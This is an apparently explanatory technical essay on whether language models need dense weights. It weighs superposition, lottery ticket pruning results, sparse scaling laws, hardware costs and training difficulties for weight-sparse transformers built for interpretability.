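Shi and colleagues report that, on the input side of the successful networks, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. About 12 per cent of the input weights were therefore nonzero, a much higher density than in the sparsest language models but far below that of ordinary ones, whose matrices are nearly full. Superposition needs each feature to have several nonzero weights, but it does not need almost all of them to be nonzero.

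There is some evidence that real language models compress a larger network in this way. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* finds that a one-layer transformer has more helpful connections between interpretable units than it has parameters.

### Overlap and complexity in sparse models

Some concepts stayed spread over several nodes in the weight-sparse models, which is more direct evidence that networks need density. Even in the simple string-closing circuit, some nodes also responded to other things in the full training text. If networks gained nothing from superposition, one might expect training with few connections to produce nodes that each do one job.

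Gao and colleagues also tested how much information the nodes carry by replacing every node in a circuit with a switch with only two values. Some circuits kept working, but others depended on how strongly a node was active. For example, the channel that tracks nested lists has distinct levels for text outside a list, inside one list and inside two. Models tended to tolerate the switches better when they had more total parameters for the same number of nonzero weights, and worse when they had fewer nonzero weights for the same total size. The results were very noisy, but one explanation is that each node carries more information when a network has few connections.

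Gao and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the remaining overlap: a little superposition may be fundamentally advantageous, or the networks may be too narrow. The results above tend to support the second, as does the finding that circuits shrink when width grows and the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. But none of these findings measures overlap directly, and no model came close to the width at which the researchers think the overlap might disappear.

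Even permanent overlap would only weakly support dense weights, because Gao and colleagues have in mind concepts that are each spread over a few nodes. A concept that uses five of 2,048 channels has nonzero weights on about 0.2 per cent of them.

They also raise the more pessimistic possibility that more capable language models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A model might, for instance, weigh thousands of clues that each matter a little, with no smaller set of concepts that summarises them. No choice of features would then make the computation simple, and removing connections would always lose something.

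A computation with no short description would be a serious problem for anyone trying to understand the model, but it would not follow that the model needs dense weights. Such a computation needs many nonzero weights, because their values and positions have to hold all of its information. A large enough network can still keep its density low. A billion nonzero weights spread over a trillion positions would give a density of one in a thousand, though the network would probably be no easier to read than a dense model.

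If each neuron can have only a few inputs, making the network wider may not make up for this, since a theorem by Grillo and Hofmann shows that some functions then also need more layers. The limit in Gao and colleagues' models is looser because it applies to each matrix as a whole, so a few neurons can have many inputs while most have very few.

### Whether extra width is enough

The superposition argument therefore implies that a sparse network will perform worse at a fixed width, but not that a sufficiently wide one must fail. Elhage and colleagues conceded much the same in 2022. They expected a network with superposition to perform as well as one several times wider without it. But they noted that the real constraint is computation, which in ordinary networks depends on the number of neurons. If a network needed computation only for its active neurons, it could give each feature its own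 neuron without extra computation, and superposition would probably no longer be the best design.

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) tests this prediction by increasing the number of neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The method splits each neuron into several, divides the original inputs among them without overlap, and then prunes the smallest weights to offset the extra output connections. According to Shi and colleagues, the wider, sparser networks were more accurate on logical tasks, especially where many features had been sharing neurons, and the same change improved several image classifiers. Splitting the inputs at random worked nearly as well as dividing them by meaning, which would be expected if the narrow networks had too few neurons. None of the networks tested were language models.

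The matched pair of language models in the main experiment is consistent with this, since the larger sparse model reached the same loss as the dense one. The theory is much less informative about how wide a sparse version of a highly capable model would have to be, because nobody knows how many features such a model uses. Adler and Shavit cite a study that found about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers who did that study thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. If a layer had 12 million channels and 12 million neurons, one for each of those features, a single weight matrix would have 144 trillion positions, and the current training method updates every position, including the zeros.

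## The case that dense solutions are only the default

Ordinary training would produce dense weights even if an equally good sparse network existed, because nothing in it favours weights of exactly zero. Useful computations can also look dense only because of the coordinates training happens to use, and researchers have had little reason to look for sparse alternatives, given the chips they work with. If these factors explain most of the density in trained networks, the capability penalty for sparsity may be due more to how people train networks than to any need for dense weights.

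### Why training leaves small weights in place

Gradient descent changes a weight only as far as the loss depends on it, so the weight of a connection that does nothing useful tends to stay near its random starting value. Any sparse solution also has countless dense neighbours, with tiny values in place of the zeros and almost the same loss, and nothing steers training towards exact zeros.

Most recipes do include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

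w ← (1 − ηλ)w, followed by the usual gradient update.

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a useless weight loses 0.01 per cent of its value per step. After 10,000 steps it is at 37 per cent of its starting value, and after 100,000 steps at about 0.005 per cent, but it never reaches zero. Gao and colleagues also use λ = 0.1, and their training program still has to set weights to zero explicitly.

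A different penalty, known as L1, would produce zeros. Suppose the loss from a single weight is ½(w − 0.05)², which is lowest at w = 0.05. Weight decay is roughly equivalent to adding a squared penalty, and adding ½ × 0.1 × w² moves the best value to about 0.045. Adding the L1 penalty 0.1 × |w| instead moves it to exactly zero, because near zero the penalty rises faster than the loss falls. Fleuret's lecture notes *L2 and L1 penalties* give the general rule for convex losses: a weight is exactly zero at the optimum if the slope of the loss there is smaller in magnitude than the strength of the penalty.

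The L1 penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which makes it awkward for gradient descent. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) describes a way around this. The simplest version writes each weight as a product, w = uv, and applies ordinary weight decay to u and v. For a given w, the smallest possible value of (u² + v²)/2 is |w|, so decay on the two factors acts as an L1 penalty on their product. The network can compute the same functions as before, but the same optimiser now tends to find solutions with zeros. Whether training gives a sparse or a dense network can therefore depend on how one writes the weights.

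However, moving the weight from 0.05 to zero in the example above raises the original loss by 0.00125. That increase is tiny, but such increases can add up across the billions of weights in a large network, and a strong enough penalty will remove connections whether or not the network needs them.

### A simple computation in rotated coordinates

A small matrix shows how rotating the axes of the residual stream can make a simple computation look dense. Suppose a layer receives two features, A and B, and has to triple A and leave B unchanged. If each feature has its own channel, the weight matrix is

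D = [3 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Half of the weights are zero. Now suppose that training has stored A along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71), which are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. If Q is this rotation, the matrix that does the same job is

QDQᵀ = [2 1; 1 2].

When A is active, the input triples from (0.71, 0.71) to (2.13, 2.13). When B is active, the input (−0.71, 0.71) comes out unchanged. All four weights are now nonzero, although the computation is no more complicated.

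The example also shows how pruning can mislead. Removing the two smallest weights from the second matrix gives [2 0; 0 2], which wrongly doubles both features. The computation needs all four weights only in these coordinates, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that it needs them in any coordinates.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, found similar hidden structure in small trained networks. Each network had to detect whether all four variables were true in at least one of several groups. A matrix C₀ first mixed the variables, without reducing the number of dimensions, to imitate the effect of earlier layers. In the example they present, the trained weights W₁ applied to this mixture had no visible pattern, but the product W₁C₀, which gives each neuron's weights on the original variables, did. Many neurons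 had positive weights on all four variables of a group, so they acted as a soft AND. Each neuron still served several groups, so expressing the weights in terms of the original variables made them easier to read but not necessarily sparse.

It is unclear how much of the density in language models this explanation accounts for. A rotation can align at most one feature with each channel, so if a model has more features than channels, some will overlap whatever axes one chooses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also leave finding an interpretable set of coordinates for dense weights to future work.

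### Chips and the choice of architecture

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks once lost this lottery. Most of the necessary algorithms existed decades before the networks became popular, but general-purpose processors were poor at multiplying matrices. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, were much better at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to classify cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

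The same chips then favoured networks built from large dense matrices. According to Hooker, unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights regardless of their position, compressed networks very well but was incompatible with the hardware of the time.

Hooker thought that the next few generations of chips would probably correct this, but they have only partly done so. According to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), recent Nvidia chips can speed up computation with a matrix if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but mainstream graphics processors still cannot use arbitrary patterns of zeros efficiently. The two-in-four pattern leaves half the weights nonzero, which is 500 times the fraction in the sparsest transformers of Gao and colleagues.

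This history makes the main comparison somewhat unfair to sparse models. Researchers have spent years refining transformers with dense weights, and the weight-sparse models use nearly the same architecture with most of the connections removed. An architecture designed for sparse weights from the start might do better. But slow hardware cannot directly explain why a sparse model has a higher loss than a dense one of the same total size, because loss doesn't depend on how long each training step takes. It can do so only indirectly, by having discouraged people from developing better sparse methods.

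### The lottery ticket experiments

The best-known evidence that density can help training without being needed afterwards comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. When Frankle and Carbin published it in 2018, researchers already knew that they could often remove more than 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. Training the smaller network from a new random start usually gave worse results, however. Frankle and Carbin suspected that the starting values were the problem, and tested this as follows:

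1. Give a dense network random starting weights, and record them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero, typically 20 per cent of those that remain.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their recorded starting values, and train again using only those connections.

They then repeated the last two steps. Removing 20 per cent of the remaining weights each time leaves about 3.5 per cent after 15 rounds. If the small network matched the full one in no more training steps, they called it a winning ticket.

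The first network tested had 266,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 21 per cent of its weights, it reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 3.6 per cent, or about 9,600 weights, it still performed about as well as the full network. Three small networks that sorted colour photographs into ten classes stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2 per cent of their weights were left.

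The starting values were crucial. When the researchers kept the connections of the digit network but drew new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the original network's once about 21 per cent of the weights remained. With the recorded starting weights, accuracy did not fall below that level until 2.9 per cent remained. The weights in the winning tickets moved further during training than the others did, so they had not simply started close to their final values.

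Frankle and Carbin conjectured that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. For example, a matrix with 100 positions contains about 17 trillion sets of ten connections, and training may need only one good set. A matrix that starts with only ten connections contains just one such set. Frankle and Carbin described this idea as untested.

The original result did not carry over directly to larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) applied the method to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. When they reset the weights to their starting values, the pruned network reached 73.7 per cent accuracy. This was 2.4 points below the full network and only slightly better than the 73.1 per cent they got by choosing the connections at random. But when they reset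 the weights to their values from about 5 per cent of the way through dense training, the pruned network matched the full one.

Researchers trained two copies of a network from the same weights but showed them the data in different orders. They then measured the error of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two trained copies. When the copies of a larger network saw different orders from the start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing, which means that they had found different solutions. When the orders diverged later in training, the error stayed low along the whole line. At the most extreme sparsities, pruned networks matched the full network only when their error also stayed low along this line. A short period of dense training seems to bring the weights to a region from which a sparse network can train reliably.

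*Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that researchers have since used the same change to find tickets in transformers. According to *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022), this early point also works for masks from a related method that keeps the trained weights between rounds of pruning instead of resetting them.

In the successful cases, the finished sparse network works without the missing weights, but dense training supplied the mask and, for larger networks, the weights from the first few per cent of training. Dense training can therefore be important for finding a solution that is itself sparse. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) suggests applying this by training a large model to discover a good representation, then extracting an efficient subnetwork and retraining it.

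Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks show one way density might help the search. Some neurons were already close to a useful pattern before training. Dense training strengthened many of these patterns and discarded others, especially on neurons with several competing patterns. In one run, the dense network reached 97.8 per cent accuracy. A network with only a quarter of the first-layer weights, reset and retrained, reached 96.3 per cent by performing a similar computation with a different arrangement of patterns across its neurons.

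Pruning also has a limit. Frankle and colleagues found no matching subnetworks with less than 13.4 per cent of the weights in ResNet-20 or 1.2 per cent in VGG-16, both image classifiers. VGG-16 is much larger, so it still had about 176,000 weights at its limit, compared with about 37,000 for ResNet-20. VGG-16's lower percentage fits the finding that wider networks can be sparser, though it was also the more accurate network. Both limits are well above the density of the sparsest transformers, which keep one weight in 1,000, but they apply only to this pruning method, and a better one might remove more weights.

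### Why choosing connections is hard

The lottery ticket experiments get their masks by training a dense network, often many times. A sparse model that trains only once has to find the right connections and the right weights at the same time. Learning a mask is a discrete problem, since each connection is either present or absent, and it is harder than the continuous problem of adjusting existing weights.

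A single neuron illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it has one input x and contributes

w₂ × ReLU(w₁x)

to the output. If both weights are zero, a small change to either one alone has no effect, because the other still multiplies the result by zero. The slope of the loss is therefore zero for both weights, even if adding the two connections together would help a great deal. A dense network rarely has this problem, because almost all of its weights start out nonzero.

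Gao and colleagues report related problems in their models. Their procedure leaves many "dead" neurons, which make training less efficient, and they believe it could explore different masks more efficiently. These problems are reason to expect that better methods would reduce the penalty, but not that they would remove it.

The researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones, mainly because of how chips move and multiply numbers. That leaves open whether a sparse model could predict nearly as well as a dense one of the same total size, even if it cost more to run.

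The limit on nonzero weights may also be stricter than readability requires. Gao and colleagues propose a mixture-of-experts model whose experts have sparse weights. Because each token would use only some of the experts, they think the model might be able to have more nonzero weights without its computations becoming tangled. If so, part of the penalty comes from setting the limit lower than necessary.

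### From small tasks to a whole language model

Ordinary training would leave the weights dense whether or not an equally good sparse network exists, so we cannot conclude that one exists just because dense weights are the default.

The lottery ticket experiments show that good sparse networks exist, but mainly for image classifiers that have more capacity than they need. Frankle and colleagues could remove about 83 per cent of VGG-16's weights at random and still match its accuracy. A language model may have much less unused capacity, because it has to store many unrelated facts. *One Loop, Two Gains* cautions that a winning ticket may not exist for every architecture, dataset or level of sparsity. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, list scalability among the open problems.

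*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pretrained large language models contain many sparse subnetworks that are sufficient for a form of reinforcement learning, and that a large enough random selection of weights reliably includes one. But this is fine-tuning, which starts from a densely pretrained model, so the result doesn't show that a sparse network could have learned everything that model learned in pretraining.

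Even if each task needs only a sparse circuit, a model that performs many tasks may need to be dense. Suppose each task uses 1 per cent of the weight positions in a network of fixed size, chosen at random and independently of the other tasks. A hundred tasks would then use about 63 per cent of the positions, and 300 tasks about 95 per cent. Real circuits overlap more than this if they share useful parts, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that a single weight can take part in many circuits. A wider network could keep its density low, but unless new tasks can reuse existing connections, the number of nonzero weights still has to grow with the number of tasks.

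## What has to be held equal in the comparison

A sparse language model can look better or worse depending on which dense model it is compared with. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the loss of sparse transformers. For a transformer with 84 million weight positions, 21 million of them nonzero, the formula gives a loss about 0.17 nats lower than that of a dense model with 21 million weights and about 0.12 nats higher than that of a dense model with 84 million, if all three are trained on the same data. The capability penalty is therefore negative when the models are matched on nonzero weights and positive when they are matched on total parameters. Matching training data or compute can change the sign again.

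### A scaling law for sparse weights

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. To find out how to include sparsity in such a formula, Frantar and colleagues trained 160 transformers. Forty-eight were versions of T5, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. These had up to 85 million nonzero weights and saw up to about 65 billion tokens. The other 112 were image classifiers. In both groups, 0, 50, 75 or 87.5 per cent of a model's weights were zero by the end of training. Every sparse model started out dense. Between one quarter and three quarters of the way through training, the program gradually removed the weights closest to zero until the model reached its target sparsity.

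At each level of sparsity, the loss fell with the number of nonzero weights along nearly the same curve, only shifted up or down. This led the researchers to the formula

L(S, N, D) = (a_S(1 − S)^b_S + c_S) · N^(−b_N) + (a_D/D)^b_D + c.

L is the loss on new data, S is the sparsity, N is the number of nonzero weights and D is the amount of training data. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the runs:

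- b_N sets how quickly the loss falls as N grows.
- a_S and b_S set how much a model gains from spreading the same N weights over more positions.
- c_S is the part of the size term that remains however far the weights are spread.
- a_D and b_D describe the benefit of more data.
- c is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

For the language models, a_S is 16.8, b_S is 0.722, c_S is 45.0 and b_N is 0.245. A dense model has S = 0, so the bracket containing S equals 61.8. At 75 per cent sparsity it equals 51.2, or 0.828 times the dense value. To shrink the size term by the same factor, a dense model would need 0.828^(−1/0.245), or about 2.16, times as many weights. A model with N nonzero weights at this sparsity therefore has the same size term as a dense model with about 2.16N weights.

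| Sparsity | Weight positions | Equivalent dense size | Share of a dense model with as many positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2N | 1.59N | 80% |
| 75% | 4N | 2.16N | 54% |
| 87.5% | 8N | 2.63N | 33% |

The last two columns describe the same models. Each nonzero weight contributes more than a weight in a dense network, but each position contributes less. Extra positions also add less and less, and going from 4N to 8N adds only about as much as 0.5N dense weights. The multipliers were almost identical for the image classifiers. They also don't depend on the amount of training data, because the data term does not contain S.

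Frantar and colleagues tested the formula on a larger model, a T5 with 2.3 billion parameters that they pruned to 75 per cent sparsity. The pruned model had nearly seven times as many nonzero weights as the largest model used to fit the formula, and its loss was close to the prediction. They also compared their multipliers with earlier pruning tests on Gopher, a DeepMind language model. In those tests, the advantage was at most 2.5 times, at 90 per cent sparsity, where the formula gives about 2.8.

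As the density approaches zero, the bracket approaches 45.0 and the multiplier approaches 3.65. At 99.9 per cent sparsity, the level of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, the multiplier would be about 3.6. Such a model would be equivalent to a dense model with 0.36 per cent as many positions, so it would need about 280 times as many positions as a dense model to match its loss.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, because the sparsest models in the fit kept one weight in eight, not one in 1,000. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results when they kept one in 64, which they attributed to imperfect pruning and optimisation. The limit of 3.65 also depends on the formula they chose. A different curve could closely fit the data at the same three levels of sparsity and then keep rising or start to fall.

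### The information in the positions

A nonzero weight may be worth more in a sparse network because its position also carries information. If a fraction p of the weights is nonzero, the choice of mask can supply up to

log₂(1/p) + ((1 − p)/p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits for each nonzero weight. This comes to 2 bits at a density of one half and 3.2 at one quarter. At one in 1,000 it is 9.97 + 1.44, or about 11.4 bits.

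Frantar and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to test this explanation. They compared free placement of the nonzero weights with the regular patterns that chips handle better, at the same density. At 75 per cent sparsity, the results were:

| Rule for placing the weights | Bits of position per nonzero weight | Dense weights that each one is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One in every four | 2.0 | 1.62 |
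| Two in every eight | 2.4 | 1.81 |
| Anywhere | 3.2 | 2.16 |

All three kinds of model have the same number of nonzero weights and the same number of positions, so the difference comes from how freely the nonzero weights can be placed. At 50 per cent sparsity the order is less clear, with free placement at 1.59, between two in four at 1.56 and four in eight at 1.67, though the estimates for the patterns come from fewer runs.

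The sizes of the gains may also indicate how much useful information a weight's value holds. If it held 16 useful bits, 3.2 more bits would raise the weight's worth by only a fifth. If it held about three, the three rules in the table would give multipliers of about 1.67, 1.80 and 2.08, close to what the researchers found. They did not measure how much information the values hold, so the match may be a coincidence.

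The 11.4 bits are an upper limit, and training probably stays far below it. Many masks are equivalent, because reordering the neurons in an MLP doesn't change what it computes. With 2,048 channels, 8,192 neurons and one weight in 1,000 nonzero, the masks of the two MLP matrices can hold about 380,000 bits, but up to 95,000 of these specify only the order of the neurons. Training also keeps only the largest weights at each step rather than searching through the possible masks.

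### Newer scaling laws

Frantar and colleagues' formula depends on how sparse the model is at the end. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found that they could leave this out. They took a standard scaling law for dense models,

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E,

and replaced the number of weights with N̄, the average number of nonzero weights over the whole of training. The remaining letters except D are again fitted constants. The rule predicted the losses of 30 models, with sparsities from 0 to 80 per cent, to within 0.016 nats on average. The best or nearly best schedule kept the model dense for the first quarter of the training compute, removed weights during the next half and then trained with a fixed mask.

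Jin and colleagues also tried the rule on a larger pair of models. The sparse model began with 1.14 billion weights and ended with half of them at zero. The dense model had as many weights throughout as the sparse model had nonzero weights on average during training. Their final scores on new text were almost the same, at 2.44 for the sparse model and 2.46 for the dense one (lower is better). Their average accuracies on four sets of test questions were 42.42 and 42.45 per cent. At the end of training, the dense model had 1.34 times as many nonzero weights as the sparse one.

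At 80 per cent sparsity, the recommended schedule keeps an average of about 40 per cent of the starting weights over training, so by Jin and colleagues' rule each remaining weight is worth two dense ones. Frantar and colleagues' formula gives 2.3, which is reasonably close. But the two laws give very different results for Gao and colleagues' models. Those models lose their weights gradually, so their density averages about 25 per cent over training, even if only one weight in 1,000 is left at the end. Each nonzero weight would then be worth 250 dense ones by Jin and colleagues' rule, compared with 3.6 by Frantar and colleagues' formula. The figure of 250 is hard to believe, because a 16-bit weight and its position hold at most about 27 bits, so each dense weight would have to contribute only about a tenth of a bit.

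The newest of these laws offers a test of whether early density is what produces the gain. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained language models that were sparse from the first step to the last. At intervals, the program removed the smallest weights and added the same number of new connections at random positions. The main set of 500 runs covers 15 million to 960 million nonzero weights and sparsities of up to 93.75 per cent. For runs that used each piece of text only once, the researchers fitted

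L = A((1 − S)^ε + P · S^μ)/N^α + B/D^β + E,

with ε = −0.0097, P = −0.273, μ = 0.847 and α = 0.327. The negative P means that sparsity helps at first, while the negative ε adds a small cost that grows as the density approaches zero.

With these constants, each nonzero weight is worth about 1.6 dense weights at 50 per cent sparsity, 2.0 at 75 per cent, and 2.2 at both 87.5 and 93.75 per cent. The number of nonzero weights stayed the same throughout training, so all of these figures would be 1 if only the average number of weights mattered. The gain therefore cannot come entirely from a dense start, although the changing masks let many more positions take part in training than the final count suggests.

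The gain also levels off in Wu and colleagues' results. Doubling the number of positions from 16 to 32 for every two nonzero weights adds almost nothing, and in some groups of models the loss rose slightly at the highest sparsities, though it kept falling in the smallest models. Wu and colleagues think that a larger network needs more data to use its extra positions. That is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that widening a network at fixed L0 still lowered the loss when only a few per cent of the weights were nonzero, since those models were small and saw billions of tokens. Extended to 99.9 per cent sparsity, Wu and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of about 2.0, but this is as speculative as the 3.6 from the earlier formula.

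### Equal data and equal compute

Researchers often make a sparse model by pruning a trained dense one and then training it further. The sparse model has then had more training than the original, so Frantar and colleagues argue that the sparse model should be compared with a dense model that also had the extra training.

A difference in training data can be large enough to reverse a result. Cerebras, a chip company, reported that sparsity made a language model's weights about five times as valuable, roughly double what Frantar and colleagues found. But the sparse model was trained on more than five times as much data as the dense one. For a setup like this, Frantar and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.48 for a sparse model with 200 million nonzero weights out of a billion, and 1.54 for a dense model with a billion weights. The sparse model has the lower loss at equal total size because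 it is trained on 100 billion tokens and the dense one on only 20 billion.

The comparison also depends on how thoroughly the dense model was trained. *CAST* (2025) estimates how much further training a language model needs to recover its original performance after half or more of its weights are set to zero in a regular pattern. The amount rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens per parameter that the dense model was trained on. Comparing against an undertrained dense model therefore makes sparsity look better than it is.

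If text is scarce, a moderately sparse model can match a dense one with fewer weights, even counting the zeros. Wu and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that any model could reach from 1.3 billion distinct tokens, with no limit on its size or on how many times it trained on them. The best model had 45 to 50 per cent of its weights at zero. To equal the best dense model, which had 2.60 billion weights, a model with about 60 per cent zeros needed only 0.68 billion nonzero weights, or about 1.7 billion counting the zeros. The main reason is that dense models benefit less from repeated training on the same text. By the fitted formula, 16 passes through the same text are worth about as much as 5.3 passes of new text to a dense model, and 7.1 to a model with half its weights at zero. This is good evidence that full density can be a handicap, but only when text is scarce and only compared with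 moderate sparsity.

Compute is harder to match, because one has to decide whether to count multiplications by zero. In Frantar and colleagues' procedure, a model that ends up 75 per cent sparse takes about 2.1 times as much compute to train as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights if the chip skips weights as soon as they become zero, and four times as much if it doesn't. For a fair comparison, the dense model should get the same total compute, with the extra used to train it on more data.

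Frantar and colleagues worked out when sparsity is still worthwhile under that condition. They expressed the amount of training as a multiple of the Chinchilla optimum, the amount of data at which a dense model of a given size makes the best use of its training compute. For their language models, 50 per cent sparsity became the best choice at less than three times this optimum if zero weights used no training compute, and at about 70 times if they used as much as other weights. For image classifiers, the figures were less than two times and about five times.

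These comparisons hold the number of nonzero weights fixed. One can instead match only compute and let each model use its best balance of size and data. When no training text is repeated, Wu and colleagues' formula implies that a model with 75 per cent zeros reaches a given loss with about half the compute of a dense model if zeros use no compute, and about twice the dense model's compute if they use as much as other weights. Today's chips are much closer to the second case. Jin and colleagues left zeros out when they matched compute, but their software only masked the weights, so their sparse runs could have used up to five times the compute they reported.

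### Where a hundredfold to thousandfold cost comes from

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar capability. They do not show how they arrived at this range or separate its causes. At least three could contribute: multiplication by zeros, slow software for skipping zeros, and training that makes poor use of the weights.

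Multiplication by zeros could account for the whole range of extra compute. Suppose that one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and that the chip multiplies by every weight, including the zeros. If each nonzero weight were worth one dense weight, the sparse model would need 1,000 times as many weight positions as the dense model, and about 1,000 times as much arithmetic per token. If each were worth 3.6 dense weights, the multiplier from Frantar and colleagues' formula, it would need about 280 times as much arithmetic. If each were worth ten, it would need 100 times as much. So even if a sparse model takes several hundred times as much compute, each nonzero weight could still be more useful than a dense one. This does not establish that zeros are the main cause, since not all of the models are this sparse and Gao and colleagues do not say whether they counted arithmetic or time on the chip.

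Skipping the zeros would avoid this arithmetic, but the remaining multiplications would have to run on the chip's slower circuits. On an H100, each one takes about 16 times as long there as on the Tensor Cores, so skipping should be faster once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that in practice it was faster only below 1 per cent.

If the two methods are equally fast when 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero, skipping the zeros would be about ten times faster when one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The model in the example above would then take about 28 times as long to run as the dense model, instead of about 280 times. That is still a large penalty, but it comes from the chip and the software. Regular patterns of zeros help less. Having two zeros in every four weights can at best double the speed of the Tensor Cores, and Gao and colleagues generally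 measured smaller gains.

Training is harder to speed up. For each weight matrix, a training step involves three large multiplications. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the third computes how the loss depends on each weight. Only the first two use the weight matrix. The third multiplies activations by error signals, both of which are dense. If the three take equal time, software that skipped every zero in the weights with no overhead would make training at most three times faster.

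Most of the results of that third multiplication go unused, because only some weights survive the step. But the program needs the results to decide which weights survive. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this choice or making it less often. The optimiser, AdamW, also needs extra memory, since it keeps two running averages for every weight, including those set to zero. When the researchers kept these averages for only the most important weights, the models learned noticeably worse.

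Starting with dense weights also takes a lot of computation. Density averages about 25 per cent over training, so a chip that skipped every zero without overhead would cut the arithmetic by at most a factor of four. Gao and colleagues also tried schedules that removed most of the weights in the first few steps, and some reached a similar final loss, so this extra computation may be avoidable. They consider the engineering problems solvable but chose not to rebuild their software to address them, because that would have slowed the research.

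It is unknown how much of the extra compute comes from poor learning. Finding out would require comparing the present models with sparse models of the same shape that had learned better, and the compute figure includes no such comparison. Better chips and software could remove a large part of the 100- to 1,000-fold overhead without changing what the networks compute. A method that learned better could also reduce the overhead on existing chips, because a smaller sparse model would then match the same dense one.

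### The lower price of sparse activations

A network pays much less for having few active neurons than for having few weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models on simple children's stories. The weights were dense, but in most of the models each MLP kept only the K neurons with the largest outputs on a given token and set the others to zero. The researchers varied K and the width M, which is the number of neurons in each MLP divided by the 256 residual channels. The final loss roughly followed

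L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015).

Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the MLPs 2.3 times wider offsets this. The researchers' main model had 8,192 neurons in each MLP and used eight of them on any token, or about one in 1,000, the same as the fraction of nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. A model without the restriction reached a similar loss with 1,024 neurons per MLP, so the restricted model needed eight times the width. For weights, the formula of Frantar and colleagues suggests about 280 times as many positions, but the two figures come from different kinds of text, and only the one for activations was measured.

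Sparse activations reduce performance less than sparse weights do because every weight can still store something the model needs for some text, whereas a weight fixed at zero can't store anything for any text. The restriction on activations also didn't apply to the attention layers. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that highly sparse transformers may not have to lose performance, but their result supports this only for sparse activations.

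Sparse activations also suit existing chips better than sparse weights do. When a neuron is inactive, its column of output weights has no effect, so a program can skip the whole column instead of picking out scattered entries. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes software that exploits irregular patterns of inactive neurons in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The software sped up training and cut peak memory use by more than 24 per cent, even at the lowest level of sparsity tested. The average number of active neurons also fell as models grew, from 39 at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 at 2 billion.

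## How much of the penalty is failed optimisation

A sparse model's loss depends on which network training reached, and a much better one with the same number of nonzero weights may exist. Researchers can't compute the best network directly, but they can change the training method while keeping the density fixed. If the loss falls, part of the original penalty came from poor training. Several such changes have had large effects, but in language models researchers have mostly tried them at densities of 5 per cent or more. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues are far below that, with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

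### Signs of trouble in the original recipe

Gao and colleagues capped the size of the gradient at every step, which they found essential for keeping training stable. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1 per cent of training. Without this warm-up, high learning rates made training unstable, and the best loss they could reach was substantially worse.

Sparser models need those high learning rates. Moving gradually from dense to sparse weights gave no benefit without the 1/√L0 factor in the learning rate. This is probably because only the largest weights are kept as the density falls, so a weight at zero needs a larger update to become nonzero again. If the learning rate stayed the same, few weights could do this and the mask would mostly stop changing.

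With it, the gradual move helped substantially, although some much faster schedules did about as well, so a long dense phase may be only one way to reach a good sparse network. Nobody seems to know yet which schedule is best. A programming error also made the embeddings, output weights and biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Correcting it made the models very slightly worse, so the researchers left it in.

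AdamW keeps running averages for every weight, including those set to zero, which may help training find useful connections. The average of a weight's gradients mostly reflects the last ten or so steps. If the gradients for a missing connection keep pointing the same way, the average stays large and the connection can return, but if they are mostly noise, they cancel out. This may be why the models learned worse without the full set of averages. Exactly which weights are kept at each step seems to matter less, since an approximate choice generally does little harm as long as the last few steps are exact.

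Dead neurons are harder to interpret. They contribute nothing, so a model with many of them is effectively narrower than it looks. To limit their number, the training program does not remove a weight if that would leave a neuron with fewer than four weights. But this rule made the loss worse, perhaps because it keeps irrelevant neurons alive. Reviving neurons should help only if they then learn something useful, and Gao and colleagues hope that better ways of restarting them will achieve this.

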